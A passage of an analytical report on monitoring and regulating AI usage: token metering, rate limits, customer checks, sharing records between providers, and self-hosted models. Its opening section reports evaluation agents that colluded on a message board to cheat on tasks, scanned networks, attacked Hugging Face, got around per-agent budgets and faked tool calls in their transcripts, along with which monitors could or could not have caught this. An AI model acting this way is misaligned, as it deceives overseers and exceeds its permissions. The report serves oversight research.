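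OpenAI gave METR a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

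Token counts alone would have been weak evidence that an agent was using the board. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining could rise with the number of reasoning tokens it used, but the heaviest users were also likely to have the hardest tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An isolated agent that spent days on an impossible task might have used as many tokens as one that spent those days helping others to cheat.

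Totals would probably have been just as uninformative about the agents' switch to attacking Hugging Face. Around midday on 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects on the board to join the attack, according to METR. They worked hard both before and after the switch, so their consumption need not have changed much. The totals should have shown a drop early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, which METR couldn't explain even with the transcripts.

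Budgets for individual agents did not limit the joint work either. Each budget limited how long one agent could run, but a project could continue after that agent stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and much more budget left, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to try experiments that could ruin their own results but would inform the group.

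The alerts in OpenAI's own report came from other sources. On 27 June, during an earlier evaluation, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. The responders traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the service unavailable. The alert that led to the discovery of the July attack came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and concerned unusual identity-related calls.

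The outage shows that volume can be a useful signal if someone meters the right quantity. Requests overloaded a shared service, and token counts don't measure those requests. Counting requests by credential would still have revealed little about individual agents, because many of them used the same credential, just as the tutoring company's pupils share a key. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage.

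OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, having built the system after learning what to look for. Still, it suggests that the decisive evidence was in the content of the agents' reasoning and actions.

Transcript content can be false, however. METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the transcript recorded one action while the agent carried out another. All the examples it found were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which seems to conflict with METR's finding. A token meter outside the agents' control would have correctly counted the tokens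 in a faked result but would not have shown that the result was false.

Rebuilding the links also took a great deal of model-to-model traffic. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of the material, often with trees of subagents under them, and spent roughly $400,000 in API credits over six days. It warns that these agents made errors, some of which it may have missed. OpenAI raised METR's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute, the limit on its Grow tier, to 400 million. METR's account would have been among the more suspicious on the service if judged only by volume and speed.

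## Usage records in the hands of regulators and other providers

OpenAI could raise METR's limit because it knew who the customer was and why its traffic was so heavy. It would know much less about an operator who buys access from several companies, because each company sees only the requests that reach its own servers. The companies could compare their usage records, or a regulator could require them to hand the records over.

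If three providers each investigate any customer who takes more than 1,000 answers a day, an operator can take 900 from each and collect 2,700 without crossing any threshold. The providers' combined records would show the total. But a tutoring company's records would look similar if it divided its pupils' questions among three providers so that one outage couldn't stop every lesson.

Combined records can also show an operator moving from one provider to another, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. With a warning from Anthropic that included payment details or the wording of the prompts, the second provider could have searched its own records for matches.

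### What has to match

Providers can't join their records by account number, because each company issues its own. They need a detail that the customer brings to both.

| Detail | What a match suggests | Why one operator's accounts may not match | Honest customers who may match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | One person or company holds both accounts | False documents, or a reseller in between | A company with several suppliers |
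| Payment card | One payer | Separate or stolen cards | Departments that share a card |
| Network address | One connection or server | Different addresses for each provider | Students at one university |
| Prompt wording | One author or program | Reworded prompts | Developers who use the same public template |

An experiment with decoy servers suggests that network addresses alone may link few records. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated unprotected AI servers and logged requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these addresses, 8 per cent contacted all four decoys and about 65 per cent contacted only one, so pooling the logs would have added nothing about the latter group. Some addresses in that group may have belonged to a single operator with many addresses, and others to people who found only one decoy. The visitors were strangers probing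 open servers, so the percentages may not apply to paying customers.

After finding a match, the companies still have to make their figures comparable, because they count cached text differently and their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They also have to compare prompts before either company deletes them.

Pooling usage records can't reveal a laboratory that buys chat logs and never sends a request itself, because ordinary customers requested the answers and every provider's records show ordinary use. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying other people's conversations an "elusive vector".

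### Customer checks by cloud companies

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government impose a similar duty on companies that supply computing power for advanced AI development. Heim and others argued in 2024 that these companies could also keep records, verify compliance and enforce rules. Ansari discusses both proposals in *Beyond Training* and notes that such checks usually concern large, identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs.

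A training job is hard to overlook. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach that figure. The cloud company renting out the chips therefore has about a month to check one customer.

A rule based on heavy computation would miss distillation requests, which use far less computing power. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure produced 1,000 tokens, and each token took 4 × 10¹¹ calculations, generating the answers took 6.4 × 10²¹ calculations, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. None of the EU, US and UK regimes that Ansari surveys imposes obligations on inference (running a model after training).

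Providers could check each customer once, when an account opens, instead of checking every request. This would make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but perhaps not by enough. If stricter checks raised the price of an account from $5 to $500, and the account still yielded 30,000 answers before the provider closed it, the checks would add less than two cents to the cost of each answer.

It is unclear whether the US requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The revocation of Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report the largest training runs, doesn't settle the question, and neither does Ansari's survey of training thresholds. Ansari describes the current practice at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as authenticating accounts and tracing requests, "not full regulatory KYC" (know-your-customer checks). Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents only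 in certain circumstances.

Ansari considers financial monitoring the closest precedent for overseeing AI requests. Banks in more than 200 jurisdictions check customers and report suspicious transactions, authorities revise the reporting thresholds over time, and international bodies help them follow money across borders. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a usage record doesn't show where the answer went, while a bank transfer identifies the recipient. A regulator with every provider's records would know which accounts bought the tokens but not who trained a model on them.

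### Available tools and adequate tools

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers 20 measures that regulators or companies could apply to AI systems in use. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari chose them from 27 candidates, keeping those that were distinct from one another and had support in both academic work and company documentation. A documented absence of the feature could count as company evidence.

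Ansari rated each measure's readiness on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", choosing the more cautious rating when in doubt. Fifteen measures, including token accounting and rate limiting, received the "currently deployable" rating because at least one major provider already runs the necessary technology.

A provider can already count every token the tutoring company uses. That count is enough for billing, but not for finding out whether one pupil's script is collecting answers for a laboratory.

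Ansari therefore also rates each measure against 12 types of adversary, which combine three resource levels with four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the user who sends requests, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. The table shows how many of the 20 measures are adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
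|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

Token accounting is adequate against three of the 12 types, none of them deployers, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two. Rate limiting is adequate against two types, the users and deployers with the fewest resources, and partly adequate against four. Neither measure applies to the other six types. These ratings fit the evidence from the distillation campaigns, in which well-resourced users spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

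Fine-tuners can train away safeguards inside a model. Account limits and other controls outside it can survive, unless the fine-tuner also runs the platform.

Seventeen of the 20 measures are inadequate against a deployer with a state's resources, which can run models on its own machines. Ansari considers rate limiting partly adequate even against such a deployer, because it must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That reasoning is doubtful, since a state with enough computers of its own doesn't need anyone else's platform. Ansari also says elsewhere that platform controls, including rate limits, lose their effect when a model runs on the customer's own hardware.

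The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater reassessed the readiness of seven randomly chosen measures, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Rate limiting was one of the five, but token accounting wasn't in the sample. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It falls to 0.53 if small disagreements count as much as large ones. Nobody rechecked the adversary ratings. Ansari confirmed the companies' features by searching their documentation for keywords, without reading all of it.

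Ansari finds that token accounting and rate limiting are most useful to a national regulator, which can require them by law, and to a cloud platform, which can apply them to all the traffic it carries. When companies regulate themselves, these tools only support other measures, because a voluntary group can't bind companies that don't join.

### Sharing between AI companies

AI companies have begun to share some evidence voluntarily. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they set up with Microsoft in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* credits the news to Bloomberg. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the companies want to detect attempts,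 identify who is responsible and block them. Security companies routinely share information about attacks in the same way.

Most of the details came from unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The report doesn't specify whether the companies exchange payment details, network addresses, prompts or only general descriptions of methods.

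It also gives no results, such as the number of accounts found or campaigns stopped. Large campaigns continued afterwards. The one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran into July, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot at the end of September. These campaigns might have been larger or lasted longer without sharing, so they don't show that it failed. To measure its effect, the companies would need to publish how many accounts they found only because of another company's warning, and how many of those warnings were wrong.

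### Privacy, business secrets and competition law

The case for pooling usage records has to be weighed against what they would reveal about honest customers. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is still unclear how much of this monitoring privacy laws allow. A request may also involve several legal systems, since a person in one country can send it to a company based in a second, which runs the model in a third.

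Companies can reduce the exposure by comparing hashes of card numbers or network addresses instead of the originals. But a hash offers little protection when there are few possible originals. IPv4, the older and still common type of network address, has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try them all in just over seven minutes and find which address produced each hash.

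Even records without names or text can contain business secrets. The tutoring company's monthly totals would show a rival supplier how fast it is growing, when its busy season starts and roughly how much it spends. The supplier could use those figures to decide what price to offer.

Competition law is already limiting what the companies share. According to Hindustan Times, they are unsure what antitrust guidance allows and would benefit from clearer guidance from the US government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre partly to share such information. Rivals could use each other's customer usage volumes to coordinate prices, and sharing lists of suspects could lead them to refuse the same customers.

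Joint refusals would also make false positives more harmful. A company that one provider wrongly bans can normally move to another. If the first provider shares its suspicion and the others act without checking, the company may lose every supplier because of one mistake. Each provider that receives a warning should therefore check its own records before closing an account.

These objections apply more strongly to a database of every customer's usage than to sharing payment details or prompt templates from accounts that a provider has already closed for fraud. Sharing these could help another provider recognise an operator who reuses them, but it wouldn't reveal an operator who takes 900 answers a day from each of three companies without attracting suspicion at any of them.

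### Models on private hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own computer. No provider then meters the requests, applies a quota or keeps a usage record. The computer's owner can keep a log, but a regulator would have to find the owner before requesting it.

Researchers can find some of these computers because their owners have left them open to the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for servers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models. Ollama has no built-in login. By default, a direct installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but some common setups can expose it to everyone.

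The number of exposed addresses rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later, with a daily average of 13,254. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total, 26 per cent of which appeared on only one day. A server's address can change, so the total is not a count of servers. The scans also miss every installation behind a firewall, where a careful operator would keep one.

The five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, so customer checks could identify who rents many of these machines. However, the rental company's bill normally shows hours of computing time, not tokens or prompts, and it wouldn't cover a computer that the operator owns.

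Elzer and colleagues' decoys imitated exposed Ollama servers for 84 days, from late June to September 2026, and received 290,887 requests. About 79 per cent were only queries about which models or software version the server had. Another 56,063 were attempts to use a model, mostly with simple tests such as multiplying two numbers. Some visitors also tried to steal credentials or install software that mines cryptocurrency.

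Most of this traffic was automated, but the logs don't show how much of it AI systems wrote. Some probably came from legitimate research scanners. The decoys had no ordinary users and no real model, so the results are weak evidence of how people use self-hosted models. They do show that an open server's log can fill with requests from strangers, and that there are no accounts to distinguish those requests from the owner's.

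Ollama can also forward requests to models in the cloud, and about 9,600 of the requests to the decoys named such a model. If a real server had been set up to forward them, the cloud provider would have recorded the strangers' requests under the owner's account.

Self-hosting creates a smaller gap in the evidence of distillation itself. A laboratory that wants Claude's answers has to get them from Claude, directly or through someone else, and those requests leave records with whichever company runs the model. Once the laboratory has trained its own model on the answers, it can run that model on its own hardware without adding to those records.
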